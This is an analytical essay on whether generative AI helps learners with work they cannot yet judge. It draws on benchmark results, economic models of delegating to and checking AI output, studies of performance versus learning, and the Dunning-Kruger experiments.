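# Does AI help with skills a learner cannot yet judge?

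## The claim and the distinctions it needs

Generative AI tools produce text, program code, images, sound and 3D models from requests in ordinary language. People use them for work they know well and for work they have never learned to do. A common view is that these tools help most when the user can already tell good work from bad. On this view, an experienced programmer gains a great deal from an AI that writes code because she can spot and discard the bad parts, while a beginner gains less and may also learn less while using it.

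The view contains two claims, one about what a learner produces with AI and one about unaided skill, meaning what the learner can do without it. Both depend on evaluation, which is judging how good a piece of work is and where it fails. A person's evaluation ability is the share of faulty work they catch and the share of good work they accept. *You can't evaluate what you don't understand*, an undated essay by the software engineer ssikira, argues that AI has made solutions easy to generate but left them as hard to evaluate as before.

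### The argument, step by step

1. AI output varies in quality, and the bad output looks as fluent as the good.
2. What a person gains from AI therefore depends on keeping the good output and rejecting or repairing the rest.
3. Judging work takes much of the skill that making it takes.
4. A learner lacks that skill for work above their own level.
5. So leverage, meaning how much better a person's output is with AI than without it, stops near that level.
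6. Learning slows too, because people improve by seeing how their work falls short of better work, and a learner who cannot see the shortfall has nothing to correct.

The claim that AI output is fluent but variable in quality has good support, though the support is weakening. The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects, and human evaluators compare the results with a professional's. One project asked for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed the fault. But the highest share of projects on which an AI agent at least matched the professional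 rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's launch in October 2025 to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, in that report. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave 41.3% for the newer model. As these scores rise, users have fewer failures to reject.

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber's idea, which ssikira draws on, is that listeners look for reasons to doubt what they are told, such as hesitation or inconsistency, and provisionally accept the rest. Fluent machine text offers few such reasons, so readers say "looks good to me" to sound and unsound work alike. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches public policy, writes in *Should You Use AI for a Task?* (2026) that his students take a confident essay as proof of good ideas, whereas his years of writing let him notice when polished prose makes no sense. This is one teacher's impression, though a teacher is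 well placed to form it.

*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) provides a useful term for the claim that gains depend on selection. The "judgement burden" is the expertise and effort a learner needs to sort usable from unusable AI output. Dang and Nguyen use it to explain why AI has narrowed gaps between people in some trials and widened them in others. Weaker users gained most where the output was reliably good or passed on the practice of experts, while stronger users pulled ahead where each person had to decide which advice to act on. Dang and Nguyen fitted this account to trials that others had already published, so its agreement with them is weak evidence.

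### When checking is cheap and when it is not

The argument depends mostly on the idea that judging work takes the skill of making it, which is also its most doubtful step. Osano (2026) gives a careful version of this idea, called "verification instability", in *Ascertaining Learning*, a theoretical paper on university mathematics. Osano argues that a popular plan for mathematics teaching, in which AI does the calculating and students check it, can undermine itself because students learn to check largely by doing the work they now hand over.

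How badly the plan fails depends on the check. Suppose a student asks an AI for the eigenvectors of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). These are the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, each by its own factor. The AI pairs the factor 3 with the vector (1, −1). Multiplying the matrix by (1, −1) gives (1, −1) back, so the factor is 1 and the AI's answer is wrong. Osano writes in one place that a student who could not have produced such a result can still confirm it, but in another that a student who could not find the eigenvectors cannot run this check. The first statement seems right, since the check needs only the definition and a little multiplication.

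Osano's other example has no such shortcut. People take a fixed catch *H* each year from a lake whose fish stock *P* changes according to

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K) − H,

where *r* is the natural growth rate and *K* the largest stock the lake can hold. The stock grows fastest at half of *K*, so the largest catch the model allows is *rK*/4. An AI that returns this figure as the sustainable catch has done the mathematics correctly and given bad advice. With *K* at 1,000 tonnes and *r* at 0.4 a year, the answer is 100 tonnes. If the true *r* is 0.36, the stock can never grow by more than 90 tonnes a year, and a fleet that keeps taking 100 will empty the lake. Nothing in the arithmetic reveals the danger. The student has to know that the estimates are uncertain and that this maximum leaves no margin, which is close to knowing how to do the modelling.

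Osano concludes that students can safely delegate only as much as they can independently verify. Osano does not test this rule, and concedes that nobody has proved that people must first build a skill by hand to check it. Most of the works the paper cites on AI's errors are from 2023. The fishery example would still hold if AI's arithmetic improved, although a better model might well add the warning without being asked.

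### Four ways of knowing whether work is good

A person's own evaluation is only one way to find out whether work is good. An outcome test shows success without expert judgement, as when a program runs or a printed part fits. Comparison sets the work beside good examples. Outside judgement comes from someone or something else, such as a teacher, an audience or another program. The argument applies most strongly where learners have only their own evaluation to rely on, and crafts differ a good deal in how often that happens.

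Take a beginner who neither programs nor produces music. She asks an AI for a script that sorts the 400 files in a folder by type, and for a mix of a song she has recorded at home. (A mix sets the loudness, tone and placement of each recorded part so that they work together.)

She can test the script by copying the folder, running the program and looking at the result. This outcome test requires no knowledge of code, but it can miss faults. If two files shared a name, the script may have overwritten one, and she will notice only if she counts the files afterwards. ssikira argues more generally that the hardest faults to see are things missing from the code, because a person has to know what belongs there. Still, a beginner can learn to count files in a minute, or ask the AI what might go wrong.

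Without a test of that kind, we would learn little from her opinion of the script. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), novice software engineering students rated 790 of 962 AI outputs (82%) as perfect and reported major errors in five. Those ratings could mean that the AI was very good or that the students missed its faults.

She can check that the file of her mix plays and measure its loudness, but neither check shows whether the voice sits too far back or the bass blurs the drums. She can play the mix beside a released song, as producers do, and she will probably hear a difference, but it is harder to hear which differences matter. *Diptych* (2026) reports a test of an AI tool for this kind of comparison. After using it, people often made longer and more technical judgements, mentioning stereo width and compression, but experts did not support those judgements correspondingly more often.

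She could rely on someone else's judgement. Dang and Nguyen studied a first-year economics course at a UK university in 2024/25. Students received podcasts, question sheets and study guides for one half of the course. The lecturer made these with Google NotebookLM, a tool that generates material from uploaded documents, and a named teaching assistant checked them all before release. The share of exam marks below the 60% boundary fell by 24.7 percentage points relative to the trend in the other half, and most of the average gain came from the weakest students. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the checking from the effect of having extra material.

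Automated judges are cheaper than human judges but, so far, less reliable. The Center for AI Safety built one for its freelance projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators passed 6.25%, though it ranked the models in roughly the right order. A layperson choosing a human judge must decide which expert to trust without the expertise to compare them, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman called the novice/expert problem. In practice, a beginner whose teacher has already trained several good engineers is in a reasonably good position.

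### What "leverage" can mean

People use the word leverage for three different achievements, each of which needs a different comparison. The beginner's mix may be better than the one she would have made alone, which is leverage as defined above, and the comparison is with her own unaided mix of the same song. Her mix may be as good as a professional's, and the comparison is with a professional's mix. Or she may become able to mix better by herself, and the comparison is with a later mix that she makes without the tool. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguished help from lasting skill in *Partners in Cognition*, long before generative AI. Perkins (1993) restates the distinction as one between effects "with" a technology, which amplify a person's powers during use, and effects "of" it, which are changes that show up without it.

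Separating these meanings reveals a gap in the argument. A beginner who cannot judge the tool's output, and accepts all of it, still gets its average quality. If that average is far above her own work, she has a lot of leverage despite having no ability to evaluate. She loses the extra gain from selecting and repairing outputs, and she cannot tell when one is a failure. So her leverage stops near her own level only if the tool's unselected output is poor or its failures do serious harm. It is much easier to defend the claim that she gets less from the tool than an expert could.

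### Good practice is not the same as learning

Lasting skill is also hard to judge because nobody can infer it from how well practice is going. Psychologists use "performance" for what a person can do during or just after training and "learning" for relatively permanent change that carries over to new situations. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which performance and learning diverged. In one, from 1979, people learned three arm movements that each knocked down small wooden barriers in a set order. Some practised one movement 18 times before starting the next, while others did the same number of trials with the movements in an unpredictable order. The first group was faster during practice, but the second group was faster overall both ten minutes and ten days later.

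Reading follows the same pattern. People who read a passage twice recalled more of it after five minutes than people who read it once and then tried to recall it. After two days and after a week, the people who had practiced recall remembered more. Learners tend to miss such differences even after a test has shown them. In a 2008 study, people learned painters' styles better when the pictures were mixed together than when they saw one painter at a time. Right after the test, most of them still said that seeing one painter at a time had helped them more. Bjork (1999) had already warned that learners' own performance during training can mislead them.

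These experiments show why good work made with AI is not evidence of learning. They do not show that AI harms learning, because none involved generative AI and many used short, simple tasks. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) apply the point to a meta-analysis of 69 studies of ChatGPT and similar tools. The meta-analysis set out to measure student learning and reported a gain of 0.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the spread of scores), but Yan and colleagues think this probably reflects immediate success on the task. They also cite a randomised trial in which undergraduates left it to the AI to check their essay drafts against the marking criteria. Students who do that give up practice in evaluation as well as writing, and by the argument above, they cannot improve unless their evaluation does.

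Much therefore depends on how people use the tool. Schneier points out that a forklift is the right way to move heavy things at work but defeats the purpose at a gym. Letting AI do the practice task is substitute use. The argument gives much less reason to worry about complement use, where the learner does the task herself and the AI explains, gives hints or checks her work.

### The case against

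AI output carries a great deal of expert knowledge, and the people who lack that knowledge have the most to gain from it, as the labour economist David Autor argues in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024). In his account, computers made information easy to get and so raised the value of the elite experts who could act on it, whereas AI can supply some of the judgement. His precedent is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with an additional master's degree who diagnoses and prescribes, which only doctors once did. Early trials in which novices gained most from AI are consistent with this view.

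Judging is also often easier than making. Diners who can't cook know when soup is too salty, and a concertgoer who has never held a violin can hear a wrong note. If taste generally runs ahead of skill, a learner can use AI to produce work that matches their taste, which may be far better than what they could make alone. And if a tool is reliable enough, its users don't need to check its output. Programmers trust compilers, the programs that turn their code into machine instructions, without reading the result. ssikira considers this objection and replies that establishing reliability requires expertise. That is true, but someone other than the learner can supply the expertise.

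The customer analogy has two weaknesses. Customers judge what reaches them, and the bathroom picture would have looked fine to them. They can also tell that something is wrong more easily than they can tell what it is. A diner who knows the soup tastes wrong may have no idea that it needs acid, and the cook has to find that out to fix the soup or learn from the mistake.

Autor does not claim that AI will do much for untrained people. He imagines replacing an old fuse box with help from a YouTube video and discovering halfway through that his box is unlike the one on the screen. AI can extend expertise upward from a sound foundation, he writes, but "absent this footing, it is a structural hazard." This foundation is close to what craftspeople call fundamentals, the basic abilities that harder work depends on. His examples involve electric shocks and catheters, so they apply less to mixing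 a song, where a mistake wastes an evening. But the trials he relies on enrolled people such as marketers, consultants and customer-service agents, and even the weakest participants probably had some footing already.

*The AI Expertise Paradox*, a 2026 reply in *Issues in Science and Technology* to a later Autor interview, accepts that AI lifts novices' output but argues that the same help makes them less likely to become experts. The reply, from Queen's University in Ontario, offers more reasoning than data. Its position is at least consistent, since a person can produce more with AI while losing unaided skill.

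### What each kind of evidence can test

Economic models can show whether the need to check the tool's work limits leverage, and how that limit changes as the tool improves, but they cannot show that people check badly. Psychological experiments, including the Dunning-Kruger studies of weak performers who overrate themselves, offer evidence on whether judging work takes the same skill as producing it. Trials that give people AI for tasks outside their expertise measure leverage directly. To measure learning, experimenters have to take the tool away and test people again, preferably after a delay. Records of programmers, chess players and doctors can cover years, but researchers have less control over what else changed.

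Comparing music production with 3D modelling is useful because learners can test whether a printed part fits but have no equivalent test for a mix. Trials that supply the missing judgement, through training or a checking tool, come closest to testing whether weak evaluation holds learners back. If it does, better evaluation should help them get more from the same AI.

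## Economic models of work that must be checked

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. A shopper can judge a coat before paying for it, but a restaurant meal only after eating it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Repairs are the standard example, because a car owner whose engine runs again still does not know whether it needed the new part on the bill.

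*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) surveys the theory that followed. It begins with the common advice to ask the mechanic to leave the replaced part in the trunk. The part proves that he replaced something, and an owner who knows cars can also see whether it was broken. So the same repair can be a credence good for one owner and an ordinary purchase for another. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. We would expect this if being able to judge a recommendation protects people, though doctors may also differ from other patients in health or in their willingness to have surgery.

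For the beginner in the previous section, an AI-made mix is a credence good, while her file-sorting script is more like the restaurant meal, because she learns something by running it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's analysis of repairs shows another limit of outcome tests. A customer who pays only if the car runs is protected from a repair that does too little but not from one that does too much, because a car with a needless new engine runs as well as one whose engine was adjusted. Similarly, running a working script will not show her whether it is five times longer than it needs to be.

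The analogy with credence goods fails on motive, because that theory is mostly about experts who profit from cheating, whereas a company that sells AI by flat subscription earns nothing extra when its tool recommends the more complicated solution. The main danger for the novice is that the tool is wrong. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) finds that buyers in credence goods markets gain nothing when they can check for free, because the expert sets prices that take the whole benefit. A novice checking a tool she already pays for does not face such an expert, so easier checking should help her.

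### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much evaluation ability is worth. Suppose a person asks an AI to do a task, checks the result, and either accepts it or throws it away. On average, using the AI is worth

pB(1 − f) − (1 − p)(1 − t)L − c

where *p* is the chance that the output is good, *B* the benefit of good output, *L* the loss from accepting bad output, and *c* the cost of checking. The other two letters describe the person's evaluation ability: *t* is the share of bad outputs she catches and *f* the share of good ones she wrongly discards.

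In a hypothetical example, the AI succeeds 80% of the time, with *B* = 100, *L* = 150, *f* = 0.05 and *c* = 5. An expert catches 90% of the bad outputs and a novice catches 20%. With AI, the expert gets 76 − 3 − 5 = 68 and the novice gets 76 − 24 − 5 = 47. Without AI, the expert's work is worth 70 and the novice's is worth 20.

| | Expert | Novice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70 | 20 | 50 |
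| AI good 80% of the time, bad output costs 150 | 68 | 47 | 21 |
| AI good 95% of the time, bad output costs 150 | 84.5 | 79.25 | 5.25 |
| AI good 95% of the time, bad output costs 600 | 82.25 | 61.25 | 21 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Among people who all use the AI, the better evaluator gets the better result, because only skill at evaluation differs between them in the formula. Yet the novice gains 27 from using the tool, while the expert loses 2 and would do better working by hand. The gain depends on what a person could do alone as well as on how well she checks the AI's work, and the novice could do much less alone.

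The gap between the two users is (1 − p) × 0.7 × L, where 0.7 is the difference in the share of errors they catch. It shrinks as the AI becomes more reliable, since there are fewer errors to catch, and grows with the loss from each error. When reliability rises from 80% to 95%, the error rate falls from 20% to 5%, so the loss per error must be four times as large to restore the original gap of 21. That could easily happen if people give better AI more serious work. For a home recording, where accepting a bad mix may do little harm, the gap is small even with an unreliable tool.

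In this example, the novice more than doubles the value of her work even though she catches few errors. The claim that leverage stops near a learner's own level is more accurate when the AI is less reliable. With the other numbers unchanged, the novice gains only if the AI succeeds more than about 67% of the time. At 50%, her result is worth −17.5, which is worse than not attempting the task.

Oddly, the formula also implies that the novice should not check at all. Her checking avoids 6 in losses but uses 5 in time and throws away 4 in good work, so she would get 50 instead of 47 if she accepted everything. In this example, checking is worthwhile only for someone who catches more than 30% of the errors. At 95% reliability, it is not worthwhile even for the expert, and each of them would get 87.5 by accepting everything.

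These results rest on three simplifications. One is that the formula gives rejected work no value, whereas an expert who rejects a bad output can do the task herself. If both people redo whatever they reject, the expert's value rises from 68 to 83.4 and the novice's only from 47 to 48.6. The expert now gains when the AI succeeds more than about 54% of the time, while the novice still needs about 67%. Between those rates only the expert benefits, which is close to what people mean when they say that AI helps those who already know the work. The expert also once again has a reason to check the output at 95% reliability.

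The example also gives both people the same *f*, *c* and *p*. Novices may well discard more good work and take longer to check it, and an expert may describe the task better and so get better output. If the novice discarded 20% of the good outputs and spent 10 on checking, her value would fall from 47 to 30 and her gain from 27 to 10. All three simplifications favor the novice. Whether evaluation ability rises as steeply with skill as the example assumes is a question for the psychology experiments.

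### When the checker and the employer want different things

The expert above would have chosen not to use the AI, and the novice would have chosen not to check its work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models both choices. An employee decides whether to hand a task to the AI and, if so, how much effort to put into checking the result. When she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand. More effort catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort catches fewer than the last and is a greater burden to her. She weighs the benefit of success, the penalty for failure and her own time. Her employer weighs the same things but cares more about errors and less about her time.

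Each employee in this model either works by hand, uses the AI without checking its work, or uses the AI and checks its work. Employees do not mix by-hand work with AI work, because if it is worth handing one task to the AI, it is worth handing over the next. A tiny difference in ability can therefore lead two similar people to work in quite different ways.

Huang and colleagues illustrate how this can hurt with an example in which the AI succeeds 65% of the time and an employee working alone succeeds 75% of the time. Success is worth 8 to her and 14 to her employer, failure costs her 6 and the employer 12, and the employer bears 30% of the cost of her effort. If doing the task by hand costs her 2 in effort, it is worth 2.5 to her and 6.9 to the employer. Passing on the AI's output unchecked is worth 3.1 to her and 4.9 to the employer. If she is poor at catching errors, checking is not worth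 her while, so she passes on the output and the employer is worse off. The employer in the example requires a value of at least 6.4, so access to AI makes an otherwise acceptable employee unacceptable.

A colleague works just as well by hand as the first worker, so their results looked the same before they had the AI, but she is much better at catching errors. She checks with moderate effort, redoes what she finds wrong, and succeeds about 80% of the time. Her work is worth 4.1 to her and 8.6 to the employer.

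Better AI can make the employer worse off for a while. Consider a poor checker who works faster, so that doing a task by hand costs her only 1. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, she still works by hand, and the employer gets 7.2. Once the AI's success rate passes about 68%, she starts to hand tasks over without checking, and the employer's value drops to 5.6. It returns to 7.2 only when the AI succeeds about 74% of the time, so the employer loses only between those two rates. Huang and colleagues find that a small improvement in checking can do similar harm, because someone may start to delegate before she checks well enough to satisfy the employer.

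In this model, access to AI can lower the value of the work only because the employee and the employer weigh errors and effort differently. If they weighed them alike, AI would just give the employee an extra option. The model is therefore less informative about a hobbyist who mixes her own songs, since she bears all the consequences of her mistakes. She could still overestimate the AI, however. Huang and colleagues examine that case separately and find that people who overestimate the AI's accuracy delegate too much, and that quality falls in more cases. Novices seem especially likely to make this mistake, since someone who misses most errors has little basis for estimating how common they are.

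In the model, an employer who can see employees checking can reward them for it, which leads more employees to check. If employees can repair a faulty output instead of starting again, the three ways of working remain and the boundaries between them hardly move.

Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's assessment. Success meant agreeing with expert readers on all 14 conditions. Over 38 cases, the clinician alone succeeded in 17 (44.7%), the AI alone in 14 (36.8%), and the clinician with the AI in 15 (39.5%). The clinician took about a third less time per case with the AI. From this they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, but that estimate rests on a single case. They present the exercise as a demonstration of method, not a test of the model, and it is not evidence that clinicians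 check badly.

### When checking decides who keeps learning

Huang and colleagues hold each person's skill fixed, but *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) lets it change with how people work. In its model, skill, effort and AI help all contribute to output, and each person adds effort until more is no longer worth it. People move up through skill levels more often when they put in more effort, and they drop down at a constant rate as they forget. Aouad and colleagues then calculate how many people are at each level in the long run.

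Suppose first that everyone checks AI output equally well. Less skilled people must put in more effort to reach the same result, so they gain skill fastest, while skilled people put in less effort and lose skill. Everyone's skill converges toward the same level.

The result can change if skilled people are better at checking the AI's work. Suppose an AI does the whole task 80% of the time and contributes nothing otherwise. A unit of effort costs 0.4, and is worth 1 if the AI has failed and nothing if it has succeeded. A low-skilled person who cannot tell whether it has failed expects a unit of effort to be worth only 0.2, so she makes no effort. A more skilled person sees the failures and fixes them, so she puts in more effort and has more chances to learn. Now suppose there are three skill levels. People at the bottom climb half as often as people slip back, and people in the middle climb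 twice as often as people slip back. In the long run, 40% of people are at the bottom, 20% in the middle and 40% at the top. Aouad and colleagues call this skill polarisation.

This split is a possibility, not a forecast. Aouad and colleagues prove that it occurs for some rates of forgetting and some sets of skill levels, using a simplified rule for turning effort into output. Broadly, the result holds only if the AI is reliable enough that people who cannot check it stop trying, or if it fails more than half the time but is powerful when it works. In both cases, the skill level at which checking starts to change people's behaviour must also be fairly low.

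The split comes from the assumption that evaluation ability rises with skill. An outcome test that anyone could run would remove the split, but equal checking guarantees only that the skill distribution has a single peak, which may be at a low skill level. Aouad and colleagues show that when the AI is fully reliable, more AI help lowers skill across the whole population because everyone makes less effort. This result assumes that people learn only through the effort they put into the task. Their model leaves out complement use, such as an AI that explains its work or makes each hour of practice more productive.

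Their model also yields a version of the dip that Huang and colleagues found, without any conflict between employee and employer. In one example, a person with no skill must decide how much effort to make before seeing the AI's output, and effort costs 0.4 per unit. When the AI is 50% reliable, she does the whole task herself and it always succeeds. When it is 70% reliable, she relies on it and the task succeeds 70% of the time. Her choice is sensible, because she gets 0.7 with no effort instead of 0.6 after subtracting the cost of effort, but the work is worse. Aouad and colleagues also find that a more powerful AI with the same reliability can lower output under some production rules, but never if people can judge the output perfectly and adjust their effort afterwards.

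Gao (2025), in *Artificial or Human Intelligence?*, finds that students' skills can split into two groups even when checking plays no part. In the model, students decide how much to learn when an AI can solve problems only up to a certain difficulty, with occasional errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time, learning to solve a problem within its range helps only in the 10% of cases where it is wrong, while learning to solve a harder one always helps. Students who learn easily go well past the AI's level, the rest stop well short of it, and few end up in between. A more accurate AI makes the students who stay below its level learn even less.

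So even if researchers found a population split between the skilled and the unskilled, this alone would not show that weak evaluation caused it. Gao's result depends on the AI not changing how hard it is to learn. If the AI makes harder material easier to learn, students generally choose to learn more, although a more advanced AI has to provide more of this help to avoid replacing them. Gao also finds that teachers can counter students' overconfidence in the AI by giving more weight to tests taken without it.

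### The measurability gap and the missing junior loop

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the idea to a whole economy. They compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person check it. The cost of doing it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking is

(checker's wage × time until the truth shows) ÷ checker's experience.

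A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, while a startup investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was good. Experience shortens the wait because experts can often predict the outcome.

Suppose an employer will pay up to 15 to have a task checked, and the quality of the work takes 20 units of time to become clear. The cost of checking is the checker's wage times that delay, divided by their experience. A novice with a wage of 1 and experience of 1 costs 20, which is more than the employer will pay. An expert with a wage of 5 and experience of 10 costs 10. But if demand doubles the expert's wage, the expert also costs 20, and the employer must either use the AI's work unchecked or not use the AI.

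Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can affordably check. They expect it to widen because computing power grows quickly and human time does not. The gap is a rough measure, since the two shares can be equal and still cover different tasks. If AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can affordably check 60%, but only 40% are in both groups, the gap is zero even though people cannot affordably check a third of the tasks AI can do cheaply. Their model therefore also tracks the overlap.

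Their forecast that checking will become the economy's main bottleneck is partly a matter of definition. Once a test can do the checking, as when a program passes its automated tests, they count that checking as ordinary work that AI can do. Human checking then covers only what nobody has yet found a way to test, so it is bound to look scarce. How much will remain is an empirical question, and computer-checked proofs in mathematics are one sign that tests can quickly take over more of the checking.

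The part of their argument that bears most directly on learners is the missing junior loop. Junior employees have traditionally become experts by doing routine work alongside experienced people, who show them which details matter. If AI does the routine work more cheaply, each firm has reason to stop giving it to juniors, and a generation later there are too few people who can check the AI. Catalini and colleagues write the growth of experience as

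δ · Tₑ^γ · (Tₘ + σTₛ)^(1−γ) − d · S

where *S* is a person's current experience, *Tₑ* time spent studying, *Tₘ* time spent on ordinary work and *Tₛ* time spent in simulated practice. The number *σ*, between 0 and 1, measures how close the simulation comes to real work, *γ* is the weight of study relative to practice, *δ* is the speed of learning, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades.

Because the formula multiplies study by practice, nobody can become an expert by study alone. In a craft where *γ* is 0.3, practice matters more than study. With no simulated practice, halving ordinary work then lowers a person's long-run experience by 38%, and cutting it by nine tenths lowers it by 80%. If the person who lost half her ordinary work spent the freed time in simulations with *σ* at 0.8, her experience would fall by only 7%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how good simulated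 practice can be and whether anyone will pay for it, neither of which the paper measures. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), an account of the work for general readers, says that practising with AI could compress years of experience into months, but offers no data.

As evidence that the loop is already breaking, Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and others. It found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated in jobs where AI mostly replaces the work, while employment held steady or grew in jobs where it mostly supports people's judgement. This shows one half of the argument, that fewer young people are getting into these occupations, but not that those who get in learn less or that those kept out would have become good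 judges of the work.

Easier checking would weaken the argument. In the worked example, suppose both people first run a program that catches 80% of the bad outputs, then check what is left themselves. The gap between expert and novice falls from 21 to 4.2, even though the novice has learned nothing. Catalini and colleagues recommend tools that make an AI's behaviour easier for experts to inspect. They distrust one AI checking another, though, because two systems trained on similar material tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of the bad outputs contain errors the program always misses, and it catches 80% of the rest. It then catches only 40% overall, and the gap falls only to 12.6. A user who was told that the program catches 80% would also trust the remaining output too much.

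### Firms that pay to keep skills in reserve

The firms in Catalini and colleagues' model have no reason of their own to keep people practising, but a firm that may need its employees when the AI fails does. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that chooses how much work to send through an employee who is worse at it than the AI. Doing so lowers output today but builds skill for when the AI breaks down or cannot handle a case. Some firms already do something like this. Shell, for instance, requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI.

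Singh and colleagues find that if employees cannot leave, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, the opposite of a missing junior loop. These employees gain the most skill from each hour of work because they are furthest below the AI and have the most room to grow.

But employees can usually leave and take their skill with them. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms in competitive markets will not pay for skills that are useful elsewhere, so trainees have to pay for them through lower wages. In Singh and colleagues' model, firms cannot outbid each other on pay, so they compete by offering jobs that teach more. If employees care little about learning, firms provide less practice than they would if nobody could leave. If employees care a lot, firms may provide plenty, but they direct it at people whose skill is already close to the AI's, because further skill raises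 those people's value in the job market the most. This may still leave beginners without practice.

Singh and colleagues distinguish the AI's reliability, or how often it works, from its capability, or how good its work is when it does. Greater reliability reduces the need for a human fallback. It also changes how much people learn, because they learn best beside a system that mostly works but sometimes fails. Firms may therefore provide the most practice at middling reliability. When employees can change jobs, greater capability leads firms to provide more practice, because Singh and colleagues assume that people learn more from an AI the further it is ahead of them.

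That assumption also explains why the least skilled gain most from practice, but it conflicts with the argument about evaluation. If learners cannot see how their work falls short of the AI's, those furthest behind would learn the least from each hour of practice, and a firm looking for a fallback would have less reason to train them.

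## Psychological experiments on judging work above one's own level

The economic models mostly assume that skilled people judge work better than unskilled people. Psychologists were testing that assumption long before generative AI, usually by giving people a test and asking how well they, or others, had done on it. The best-known experiments are by Kruger and Dunning (1999). In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, they argue that in many fields a person needs the same skills to do a task well and to tell whether anyone has done it well. In grammar, their clearest case, someone who writes "between you and I" because she thinks it is correct will see nothing wrong with the same words in another person's essay.

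### Four studies of students

In each of the four studies, Cornell undergraduates took a test and then estimated the share of fellow students they had outperformed. Kruger and Dunning focused on the quarter with the lowest scores.

| Test | Students | Bottom quarter's real percentile | Percentile they gave themselves | Real score | Score they guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising funny jokes | 65 | 12th | 58th | – | – |
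| Logic | 45 | 12th | 62nd | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 61st | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13th | 53rd | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

The best students, by contrast, underestimated themselves. In the logic study, the top quarter scored at the 86th percentile but placed themselves at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning think these students judged their own answers correctly but assumed that everyone else had found the questions easy too.

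The second half of the grammar study comes closest to the situation of a learner who uses AI and has to judge work she did not make. Four to six weeks after the test, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back, and each graded five other students' tests without an answer key. The weak students' grades were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the strong students' by about 1.8. The correlation between the grades and the true scores was 0.37 for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

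The graders then reviewed their own tests and rated themselves again. The strong students raised their estimate from the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to their true place at the 89th. The weak students moved from the 61st to the 65th, a change small enough to be due to chance, even though they had just read better answers than their own. This supports the last step of the argument about learners, that people who cannot see the shortfall in their work do not know what to correct. But the groups were small, and the correlations are noisy because each grader marked only five tests.

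In the fourth study, Kruger and Dunning changed people's skill to see whether their judgement would change with it. They used versions of the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. To test the rule, you must turn over the A and the 4, because a vowel behind the 4 would break it. People often turn over the 7, though nothing behind it could break the rule.

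After the test, a random half of the students spent ten minutes studying a packet that taught the method, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each of their own answers as right or wrong. Among students from the bottom quarter, those who had studied the packet judged 9.3 of their ten answers accurately on average, compared with 3.5 for the others. The untrained students did worse than chance because they had got nearly everything wrong but believed that most of it was right. The trained students lowered their estimated score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

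Ten minutes of teaching made weak students almost as good at spotting their errors as the best students were. But the puzzle depends on one trick, and anyone who learns it can both solve the puzzle and mark it. We therefore can't tell from this study whether people can learn to judge work without learning to do it.

### The statistical objection

Critics say the Dunning-Kruger pattern would appear even if weak performers were not unusually bad at judging their own work. Regression to the mean, combined with most people's belief that they are better than average, would be enough to produce it. When two measures are only loosely related, people who score lowest on one tend to score closer to the average on the other. One of these critics suggests in Fortune (2023) that the mathematics behind the effect may be incorrect.

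Kruger and Dunning's logic data show that a similar pattern would appear even if students' estimates did not depend on their scores. On average, students put their test results at the 61st percentile. If every student had given that estimate regardless of score, the bottom quarter would have overrated itself by 49 percentile points, compared with the actual 50, and the top quarter would have underrated itself by 25, compared with the actual 18.

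Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection. They answered that regression alone would make the errors at the two ends equally large, whereas the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times the top quarter's. Their answer does not rule out regression combined with a general habit of rating oneself above average, because that habit increases the error at the bottom and reduces it at the top.

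Later replies to the regression objection are better. In *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Dunning (2011) points out that "regression" names the weak link between people's scores and their self-ratings without explaining it. One possible reason for the weak link is that short tests measure skill imprecisely, but when Dunning and colleagues corrected for that, the lowest scorers' overestimates hardly shrank. Offering students $100 for guessing their exact score did not make their estimates more accurate, and nobody won the money.

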